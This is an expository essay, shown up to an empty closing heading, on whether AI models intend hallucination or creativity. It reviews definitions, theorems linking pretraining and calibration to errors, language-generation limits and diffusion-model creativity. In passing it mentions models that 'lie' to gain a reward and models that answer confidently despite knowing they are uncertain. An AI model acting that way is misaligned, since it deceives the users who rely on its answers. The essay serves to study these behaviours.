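# Do AI models mean to hallucinate or to create? Intent, and how training produces both behaviours

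## The claim that models intend neither creativity nor hallucination

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or other material after training on very large collections of examples. They write new poems, propose proteins that do not occur in nature, and cite court cases that never took place. Researchers commonly call the poems and proteins creative and the court cases hallucinations. Because the same systems produce both, the question arises whether one explanation covers both, and whether a model in any sense means to do either.

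Chakraborty and Masud (2024), in *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, give a common answer. An AI model, they write, "does not intend to be creative or hallucinated". Its training data, the modelling paradigm and the parameters it has learned induce both behaviours "as a by-product". They make the remark in passing, on the way to their main interest, which is whether hallucinated output can have creative merit. But it contains at least four claims, which do not stand or fall together:

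1. Models have no intention to be creative and none to hallucinate.
2. Training data, modelling paradigm and learned parameters are enough to explain both behaviours.
3. Both behaviours are by-products, that is, neither the aim of the process that made the model nor what that process selected for.
4. Some of the output may deserve the word "creative" all the same.

Chakraborty and Masud never explicitly state the claim about the word "creative", but they rely on it. For instance, they expect that even a model that never hallucinated could do creative, if predictable, work.

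Even if data and parameters are enough to explain a model's output, it does not follow that the model lacks intentions. A complete account of a novelist's neurons would explain her novel without showing that she did not mean to write it. If a neural network has intentions, they consist in its parameters and the activity these produce, so listing the parameters among the causes does not settle whether it has any. A behaviour can also be intentional if it arose as a by-product. Reading is presumably a by-product of human evolution, which took place without books, yet people read on purpose.

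### How a language model writes

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A separate step, sampling, picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

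p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The network's calculations depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they start out more or less random. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program feeds the network a large body of text and checks at each position how much probability, p, it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, which is large for a confident wrong guess, and the program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers adjust the parameters further in post-training, using example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards.

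Suppose a model is given the prompt "The capital of Saudi Arabia is" and assigns "Riyadh" a probability of 0.90 and "Jeddah" 0.06. Sampling will then produce "Jeddah" about six times in a hundred. Lowering a setting called temperature makes such unlikely draws rarer, and raising it makes them more frequent. But randomness is not the only cause of false answers. Chakraborty and Masud point out that a model can hallucinate even at low temperature if its parameters give the wrong token the higher probability.

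This procedure produces true and false sentences in the same way. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the US standards agency, treats false output as a "natural result" of the design, because models approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, which sometimes yields accurate text and sometimes doesn't. This supports the claim that data, paradigm and parameters suffice, but only in outline. It explains how a model can invent a court case, but not the harder matter of why it invents one in reply to one question and admits ignorance in reply to the next.

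### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It is hard to say what the statement must contradict to count as false.

In early work on images, according to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, "hallucination" was a positive term for how models sharpened a blurred face by adding detail the input lacked. Researchers on machine translation then used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its later use in summarisation, where an unsupported phrase counted as a hallucination even if it was true, and in work on chatbots, where it came to mean almost any fluent factual error.

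An answer can contradict the prompt, including any document the user has supplied, or it can contradict the world. *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of an answer that contradicts only the prompt. A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but still a hallucination, because the question was about the document. Bang and colleagues also judge answers against the model's training data. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that answer was out of date, but it agreed with everything the model had been given, so they class it as a factual error, not a hallucination.

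Liu and colleagues try to bring order by making the standard explicit. Whoever judges an answer must fix a reference world W, which settles what is true; a view V, the part of that world which the model can see; and a conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when sources disagree. A truth function T then labels each claim as true, false or unknown. An output y, given in reply to a prompt x, contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims comes out false:

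there is a claim c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false, given W and P

Their example is a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by the question of where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if W is the passage, but correct if W is the real world. The definition classes claims that nobody can settle as unknown rather than as hallucinations, so it is narrower than one that includes unsupported statements. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across current benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

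Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. They set aside cases in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but answers confidently anyway because of its training or the prompt. Their formula does not seem to exclude these cases, since it depends only on the claims in the output. Elsewhere, they also allow that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by overstating what it can tell from partial information. If hallucinations were honest mistakes by definition, no model could intend one, and half of what Chakraborty and Masud say about intention would be true by definition. A definition based only on output leaves open whether models can intend to hallucinate, as it should at this stage.

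Several writers would replace "hallucination" with "confabulation", which has the same problem. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with a plausible story without recognising that it is wrong, as some patients with dementia or brain injury do. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about chatbots, but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition systems, which take in sound and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke. They add that the systems resemble patients in their behaviour, but that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. NIST has adopted "confabulation" as its official term, and notes in a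 footnote the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both make the systems sound human.

The argument from perception seems sound, but a system's lack of sensations is not evidence about whether it has goals. The word "confabulation" also carries an assumption about intent. Smith and colleagues define it as the production of a false memory "not intended to deceive", and de Boer and colleagues also include lack of deceptive intent in their definition. Using the word for a model's errors therefore assumes an answer to part of the question about intention, and neither group tests that assumption.

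Researchers do not agree on what "confabulation" means. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The paper separates this from consistent errors learned from bad data and from cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still used the narrow sense in 2026. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a work on the philosophy of memory, argues that falsity does not belong in the definition, because the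 same confabulatory process might produce a true memory or a false one. Next-token prediction can likewise produce true or false statements by the same process. As Liu and colleagues remark, though, it is unrealistic to try to replace "hallucination" now, and in its ordinary technical use the word implies nothing about what the model intended.

### Creativity and intention

Most research starts by defining creativity as the production of something both new and valuable. This excludes a random string of letters, which is worthless, and a photocopy of a good sonnet, which isn't new. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the maker must also have intended to produce the thing.

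Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of research on the subject, appear to side with those who require intention. They call creativity "deliberate and goal-driven" and hallucinations typically unintended. Chakraborty and Masud's column denies that models intend to be creative, but the two positions may be compatible. In the survey, the people who do not intend the hallucinations are the model's designer and its user. Someone who asks for a sonnet wants a sonnet, and someone who asks for a date does not want a wrong one, and both could be true even if the model had no goals. Alansari and Luqman do not say whose deliberation is behind a poem. If it also belongs to the people involved, the survey does not contradict the column and offers no evidence about what goes on in the model.

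Chakraborty and Masud do not define "intend". A workable definition is that an intention is a state that represents an outcome as a goal and guides behaviour towards it. Philosophers have often asked for more, but an experimenter can look for such a state inside a network, and the definition does not presuppose consciousness. Both parts of the definition are necessary. Water reliably runs downhill without representing the valley, and a network might represent that a sentence is false without that representation affecting its output.

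Evidence that a model has goals is not by itself evidence that it intends to hallucinate or to be creative, because its goals may be for other outcomes. A student who misremembers the date of a battle still intends to give the correct one. Similarly, a model might have an internal state that steers it towards a rhyme but none that steers it towards originality.

### "Draw like Dürer"

Chakraborty and Masud give an example in which whether a model has hallucinated depends on the request. A user asks an image generator to "draw like Dürer", the German painter and printmaker of around 1500. They say the model has hallucinated if the picture is not in Dürer's style, but not if it exactly reproduces a Dürer from the training set. They are less sure about a new picture in his style, which they write may not be an original work but "an inspired representation" of Dürer's art.

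The picture that misses Dürer's style is an unusual kind of hallucination. The model did not do what it was asked, but an image without a caption asserts very little, so it contains hardly any false statements. NIST's definition of confabulation covers this case because it includes output that diverges from the prompt. A definition based on false statements does not clearly cover it. The picture might also be very good. A striking image that owes nothing to Dürer is new and perhaps valuable, and it fails only as a response to this user's request.

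The exact copy has the opposite profile, with perfect fidelity and no novelty. The new picture in the old style seems to meet both conditions for creativity, provided that a new composition is novel enough. Anyone who requires a new style would not call it creative. Chakraborty and Masud conclude that faithfulness to the prompt lets us judge creativity and hallucination separately in all three cases, but that we cannot directly determine how hallucination affects creativity. They are right about the example, which is a reason not to treat creativity and hallucination as the same quantity.

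If the generator produces an attractive new woodcut in Dürer's style, it has succeeded for a user who wanted something like Dürer. But if another user asks to see a little-known print by Dürer himself, and the system returns the same image with his name and a date underneath, the result is a fabrication, even though the drawing is identical.

The same is true of text. Alansari and Luqman give an example of fabrication in which a model, asked who first travelled to Mars, answers that Sarah Collins did so in 2022. That sentence would be unobjectionable as the first line of a science fiction story. *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)* (2025) builds on this observation by proposing that developers amplify hallucinations and treat them as "creative sparks" where users want imagination rather than fact. But a story that both sides treat as a story presents nothing as fact, so much of what the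 proposal would amplify is not, strictly speaking, hallucination. Oliver Bown, in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, is wary of associating hallucination with creativity at all. He was answering a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that hallucinations are a good thing because the strength of its GPT models lies in their creativity. Bown objects that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong.

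Some requests allow a check for both originality and correctness. Chakraborty and Masud distinguish objective prompts, such as a list of the world's capitals, from subjective ones, such as a poem, which have no exact standard. Computer code falls in between, because a programmer can admire an unusual solution and also test whether it works. A program that passes the tests in an unexpected way is new, useful and correct, so invention does not always come with errors.

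Intending a hallucination therefore takes more than intending to produce a particular sentence. If a state steered a model towards the sentence about Sarah Collins, that state would be an intention to produce the sentence, but a novelist could have the same intention. To intend the hallucination, the model would also have to register that the user wants a fact and that the sentence is false or unsupported, and its goal would have to include presenting the sentence as fact.

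## Training data and the prediction objective

The simplest explanation for a model's falsehoods is that it read them somewhere. Training text is full of mistakes, and models do repeat some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If that were the whole explanation, clean data would cure hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that it would not. Their theorem concerns pretraining. It shows that a model can learn from nothing but true sentences, learn to predict them well, and still produce plausible false ones. (The rest of their paper, on grading that rewards guessing, concerns later stages of development.)

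Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model could have produced these dates even if nobody had published them as his birthday, because it had presumably learned what a birthday looks like without learning his.

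Not every model has to make errors. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites random passages from an error-free training set. But both would be bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining rewards. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the source of its training text would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. So a useful theorem about errors has to apply to models that predict text well from a limited sample, and exclude these special cases.

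### From producing text to judging it

The proof compares producing valid text with telling valid text from invalid. Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays, divided into valid texts V and errors E. Training text comes from a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The pretrained model is another distribution, p̂, over the same texts.

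Now imagine a quiz. A coin toss decides whether the contestant sees a valid text, drawn from p, or an error, picked at random from E. The contestant must say whether the text is valid. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues count the model as accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as rejecting it otherwise. They then prove that

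err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the model's error rate, the total probability p̂(E) that it gives to errors.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz questions it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. If T is the set of texts that the model accepts, δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to T and the probability that the training distribution gives to it, |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

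The model can fail the quiz by accepting errors or by rejecting valid texts, and each kind of failure leads to false output in a different way. Each error comes up in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model accepts an error only if it gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|. So each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

It is less obvious how rejecting valid texts leads to errors, because rejecting a valid text is not the same as generating a false one. Suppose that 20% of training text, by probability, consists of texts the model rejects. A calibrated model must also put about 20% of its own probability on texts it rejects. But it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, and at most |V| of them are valid, so the valid ones can account for a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. If errors far outnumber valid texts, almost all of the 20% must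 fall on errors.

For example, a model might get 10% of the quiz wrong and have a δ of 0.02. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 0.003, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The error rate is then at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0.02 = 0.177, so the model would produce falsehoods more than one time in six.

The bound can be very close to the true rate. Suppose users ask only about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training sample, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. In the version of the theorem that Kalai and colleagues give for prompts, the threshold here would be 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below that, so the model rejects every date, including the true ones. This makes err_iiv 0.5, and since the model accepts nothing, δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, also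 rounds to 99.7%.

### Why pretraining produces calibration

The theorem holds for any model, but it is informative only if δ is small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, like requiring that, over all the days when a forecaster gives a high chance of rain, it rains about as often as forecast. A model that knew nothing and gave every text the same probability would meet this requirement.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Multiplying the probability of every accepted text by a factor s, and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would change the training penalty, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training distribution. At s = 1, the penalty's rate of change with respect to s is equal in size to δ. If δ is not zero, slightly raising or lowering s from 1 would therefore lower the penalty, so training can reduce it further. Kalai and colleagues assume only that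 the network is flexible enough to approximate this adjustment, which seems safe for a large network.

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that adjusts a model by rewards. The argument therefore supports a conclusion only about pretrained models. A finished chatbot may avoid the bound, but only by losing calibration in the sense of δ.

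Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that models hallucinate mainly because they write one token at a time. On that explanation, a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with something, and a date is the natural choice. Kalai and colleagues seem to be right to reject it, since their proof applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, however the system produces its output.

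### Facts seen once

The bound matters most where truths and falsehoods look alike. No rule connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model that has not read the date has no way to recognise it. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary and prove a separate theorem about them. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

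err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" is the smallest such number across all questions. If all the corrections are small, the error rate is at least about sr. So if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because their number indicates how much the data is missing. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person. The estimated chance that the next statement is about someone new is 200/1,000, or 20%. If so many people appeared only once, there must be many others who could easily have appeared but didn't. So about a fifth of questions from the same source will be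 about people the model has never read about. Even if it has memorised every birthday in the sample, its guess on each of these questions has one chance in 365 of being right.

The 20% figure holds only for a large training set. With a million examples, the term that depends on N is about 0.12, so with 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to sr for large N, so the lower bound can't be raised much under the same assumptions.

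Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. The theorem already covers text in which some questions are answered this way, and such answers count as valid. But in the formal setting, how often a question gets an "I don't know" is unrelated to whether the model's sample included the answer. Similarly, in real text, writers say "I don't know" about things they themselves don't know, so a model that learns to imitate them will not necessarily say it when the model lacks the answer.

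The training data states each national capital many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is about zero and the theorem doesn't imply that a model will make any errors on them. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a model can learn to tell a correct spelling from an incorrect one even in a sentence it hasn't seen, and err_iiv is small. These results remove one reason to expect errors on capitals and spelling, but they don't prove that a model will get either right.

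Books and articles are usually listed in several places, such as library catalogues, their writers' web pages and other people's bibliographies, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such information less well than databases do. That may well be true, but then the theorem about facts seen once doesn't explain one of the most familiar kinds of hallucination.

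The theorem also assumes that right answers are unrelated to one another, that each can be written in only one way, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text, though real users' questions do not. Kalai and colleagues expect most departures from these assumptions, and mistakes in the training data, to produce more errors. The exception is calibration, which a developer can deliberately give up to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues also report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

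This is good evidence for part of Chakraborty and Masud's claim that hallucination is a by-product. In this setting, the data contains no falsehoods and the penalty does not favour them. The model still produces them because it is fitted to a limited sample and must assign some probability to sentences outside it. When those sentences concern arbitrary facts, the sample provides no basis for separating the true ones from the false.

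### How a model produces new valid sentences

A program that recites its training data avoids all these errors, but it never writes anything new. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies the problem of writing something new in a very simple form. In its model, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary secretly chooses a language, K, from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals K's strings one by one, in any order, so long as every string eventually appears.

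After each string, an algorithm must reply with another string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K and has not yet appeared. The adversary never shows the algorithm a string from outside K or tells it whether its replies were valid. In this respect the game resembles pretraining on error-free text, which contains many true sentences but no examples labelled as false.

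Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied an older version of the game, in which the algorithm must work out which language the adversary chose. Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible in general, even for fairly simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, by contrast, is always possible for any list of languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on.

One of their examples uses numbers in place of sentences. Every candidate language is an arithmetic progression, which either starts somewhere and goes up forever or runs forever in both directions. Suppose the adversary reveals 10 and 16. The step between successive numbers could be 1, 2, 3 or 6, but in every case 22, 28 and 34 belong to the true language, K. The algorithm can therefore keep adding 6 to produce new, valid numbers without ever knowing what K is.

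The algorithm's outputs may also be a small part of the valid outputs it could have produced. If the true step is 3, an algorithm that adds 6 will never produce 19 or 25, although both are valid. An algorithm that adds 3 will produce them, but half of its outputs will be wrong if the true step is 6.

More examples would settle the step size, but not whether the progression has a lower end or where it is. Say the adversary has revealed every third number from −20 to 100. If K starts at −20, then −23 is an error. If K runs in both directions, −23 is valid, and so are infinitely many numbers below it. The revealed numbers fit both possibilities, and if the adversary then reveals −23, the same doubt arises about −26. An algorithm that always tries lower numbers will keep making errors if K has a lower end, and one that never tries them will keep missing valid numbers if K has no lower end.

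For lists of candidates in general, a natural strategy is to generate from the first candidate that fits the examples and move to the next when a new example contradicts it. But if an early candidate contains everything in K plus other strings, no example from K will ever contradict it, and the algorithm may produce invalid strings forever. Similarly, true sentences alone can't rule out a hypothesis that also permits false ones.

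Kleinberg and Mullainathan get around this by preferring narrow hypotheses. At each step, their algorithm looks at a finite but growing part of the list of candidate languages and drops those that do not fit the examples. It then keeps only those contained in every earlier candidate that fits. The remaining languages form a sequence, each contained in the one before, and the algorithm generates from the last. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that this works because K eventually joins the sequence permanently. Every language after K in the sequence is a subset of K, so anything the algorithm then produces is valid.

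### Validity and breadth

Early in the game, the algorithm generates from languages that are too large and produces invalid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. It avoids these errors later by narrowing its output, and may confine itself to ever smaller parts of K. They compare this to mode collapse, a fault best known from image generators, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that they left open whether every successful algorithm must lose breadth in this way.

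Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that for most interesting lists of candidate languages, avoiding hallucination means giving up breadth. In their setup, the examples are random draws from the true language, K. An algorithm is consistent if the probability that it can produce anything invalid, or repeat an example, goes to zero as the sample grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen member of K goes to one. A program that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates but has practically no breadth.

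They prove that no algorithm of a very general kind can have both properties when Gold and Angluin's problem is unsolvable for the list. If an algorithm had both, its possible outputs would eventually be exactly the unseen members of K, so one could work out which candidate was K by checking which strings the algorithm could produce. That is impossible for these lists. The argument requires a way to check whether a generator can produce a given string, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that one exists for every system that generates text token by token, including current language models. The result still holds if the algorithm is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings, provided that it eventually settles on a fixed set of outputs.

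The result is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because the definitions depend on what a model can produce, not on how often it does so. A model that would write one false sentence in a trillion fails the test of consistency, just as one that constantly writes falsehoods does. A model could also lack breadth in this sense and still produce far more text than any reader would need. The theorem does not quantify the trade-off between errors and variety, so it does not show that making a chatbot more accurate must make it noticeably duller.

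Kalavasis and colleagues also find that an algorithm can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list if it sees strings from outside K, labelled as such. In the example with the progressions, someone would eventually tell the algorithm that −23 is wrong. The researchers suggest that feedback after pretraining could provide this information, although a real developer can supply only a limited number of corrections.

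Pretraining favours models that spread probability widely, because it penalises a model far more for ruling out a true sentence than for giving some probability to false ones. If a model gives a true sentence zero probability and that sentence appears in the training data, the penalty is −log 0, which is infinite. If the model instead gives every true sentence 90% of the probability it should have and spreads the remaining 10% over falsehoods, its penalty rises by −log 0.9, or about 0.1 per text. The objective still discourages falsehoods, because any probability they receive is taken from true sentences.

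The same pressure is one source of a model's ability to write new sentences. A model that only repeated sentences from its sample would predict the next batch of text badly, so it has to extend the patterns it has found. The new sentences are valid where the patterns hold, but most are false where there is no pattern, as with birthdays. Originality, in a minimal sense, is therefore as much a product of the data and objective as error is. But validity and novelty are not enough for creativity, and the theorems do not measure value. The numbers 22, 28 and 34, for example, are new and valid, but nobody would call them creative.

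### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A stronger claim is that no language model, however it is built or trained, can avoid hallucinating. The best-known argument for it comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Xu and colleagues. It adapts the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, set it out step by step. Every language model is a computer program, so one can number all the models in a family, and one can number all possible questions too. Put the models in the rows of a table and the questions in the columns. Then invent a set of correct answers by going down the diagonal and changing each entry:

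| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. Further training does not avoid this, because the resulting model is also in the table. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to show that each model fails on infinitely many questions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adapts the argument to models that assign probabilities to answers, by making each model's most probable answer to its own question incorrect.

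The obvious objection is that the proof defines the "correct" answers as whatever the models did not say, regardless of what is true in the world. It shows that every model would give wrong answers under some possible set of truths, but not that the truths people ask about form such a set.

Mohsin and colleagues partly answer this with another argument, in which the truths are not made up for the purpose. The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it in every case. If a model answered yes or no to every such question and was wrong only finitely often, one could list its mistakes, correct them, and so solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the model must be wrong infinitely often. The example is not far-fetched, since programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate.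 But the proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that it could refuse, but object that refusing reveals its incompleteness. It does, but a model that refuses has not given a false answer.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal argument by proving that a single set of truths can make every language model fail on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of a failure can be made as small as one likes. The two results are compatible because users may very rarely ask any of the infinitely many questions on which a model fails. Suppose that users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A model that fails on every question after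 the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but users will meet a failure only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises questions with their answers and returns a blank for anything else. The program works if the training answers are always acceptable, the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions, and there are enough training questions. The number needed can be enormous, because the proof assumes nothing about language and so cannot use its patterns. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case the program needs to have seen nearly all the strings that users might type. Suzuki and colleagues offer the program only as a tool for the proof, but they show that without further assumptions no other method could do much better.

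Suzuki and colleagues' result shows that the diagonal argument is a poor explanation of the hallucinations people meet, though it does not show that hallucination will become rare in practice. They argue that if these hallucinations are frequent enough to matter, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. The bound for arbitrary facts is a much better explanation, because it concerns ordinary questions and predicts which of them will lead to hallucinations.

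Suzuki and colleagues, like the other side of this dispute, count an output as a hallucination if it is not on a list of acceptable outputs. A program that always says "I don't know" is a language model by their definition, so the strengthened diagonal theorem applies to it. It can fail on infinitely many questions only if "I don't know" is an unacceptable reply to infinitely many of them. That reply may be unhelpful, but it is not a plausible falsehood presented as fact. Neither are the blanks returned by the memorising program, which never states a falsehood if its training answers are true.

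Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful machine that does not hallucinate. It consists of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This example refutes the claim that every possible language model must hallucinate.

A program that always abstains doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is badly calibrated. Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 1% of training text. The program gives that reply a probability of 1, so δ is 0.99. In the quiz it rejects every other valid text, so err_iiv is 0.495. Twice 0.495 minus 0.99 is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that the program makes any errors.

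None of these theorems rules out a model that answers a wide range of questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Such a model would have to depart from the calibration that pretraining produces. It would also need a way to tell which answers it lacks, and a collection of true sentences does not directly provide one.

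## Architecture and what it prevents a model from learning

Diffusion models, the kind of system behind many image generators, make pictures that nobody has seen before. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only output its own training pictures. The originality of real models must therefore come from a failure to meet the objective, but that alone does not explain why the new pictures are sensible.

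To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to each picture in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To generate a picture, a program starts from random noise and uses the network to remove it little by little. At each step the network estimates the score function, which gives the direction in which changing the pixels of a noisy picture x would raise its probability fastest. This is the gradient of log p(x), where p is the distribution of noisy pictures at that stage.

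For a finite training set, one can write down the ideal score exactly. Suppose that at some stage a noisy picture consists of a training picture y, dimmed by a factor a, plus noise with variance 1 − a². The factor a is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for pure noise. Then

s(x) = Σ w(y | x) × (a·y − x) / (1 − a²)

The sum runs over all the training pictures, and w(y | x) is the probability that x started out as y. Each training picture pulls x towards a dimmed copy of itself, and the pictures that x most resembles pull hardest. As x gets closer to one of them, that picture's weight rises, so it pulls x closer still. By the end a single training picture has all the weight, and the output is a copy of it.

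### Locality and equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli study convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. Such a network generally cannot compute the ideal score, for two reasons. First, its output for each pixel depends only on the patch of the picture around that pixel, a property called locality. Second, it applies the same filters everywhere, so if the input shifts, the output shifts with it. This property, called translation equivariance, means the network has no information about where in the picture a patch lies.

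Kamb and Ganguli derived the best approximation to the ideal score under these limits. The formula keeps its form, but its weights come from different comparisons. With equivariance alone, the program compares the whole noisy picture with every shifted copy of every training picture, so it can only output shifted training pictures. With locality alone, it compares each patch with the patches at the same position in the training pictures, so the top left of the new picture can match one training picture and the bottom right another. With both limits, a patch can match any training patch from any position. Kamb and Ganguli call this last version the equivariant local score machine, a set of equations with no network to train.

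Most convolutional networks surround the image with a border of zeros, which lets them detect when a patch is near an edge. Kamb and Ganguli account for this in their equations by allowing edge patches to match only edge patches, and corner patches only corner patches.

Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. Black pixels have the value −1 and white pixels +1. For a noisy picture, the odds that it started out white rather than black are exp(2aS / (1 − a²)), where S is the sum of its pixel values. The ideal score uses the sum over the whole picture, so every pixel gets the same odds and the picture turns entirely black or white.

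A local machine with patches of 3 × 3 pixels uses the sum over each patch instead. Halfway through, when a is 0.5, a patch whose values add up to 1.5 has about an 88% probability of having been white, so the pixel at its centre moves towards white. Elsewhere in the same picture, the values in a patch may add up to −1.5, so the pixel at its centre moves towards black, and nothing makes the two pixels agree.

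Kamb and Ganguli prove that in the finished picture, each pixel equals the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. If the training pictures are two blank ones, one black and one white, every pixel must have the majority colour of its own 3 × 3 patch. A single white pixel on black fails this test, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. A white stripe one pixel wide also fails, but a stripe two pixels wide passes, since each of its pixels has six white pixels in its patch and three black. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and its left and right edges join up, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes pass, as do many more patterns that aren't stripes, and all of them are mosaics of patches from the two blank pictures.

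Kamb and Ganguli use "creativity" for output that is far from the training data yet meaningfully related to it, so even these patterns count as creative, although they are worthless. When the training data is photographs or drawings, the patches contain edges, textures and parts of objects, so a mosaic of them is more likely to be worth looking at.

### How well the theory predicts real networks

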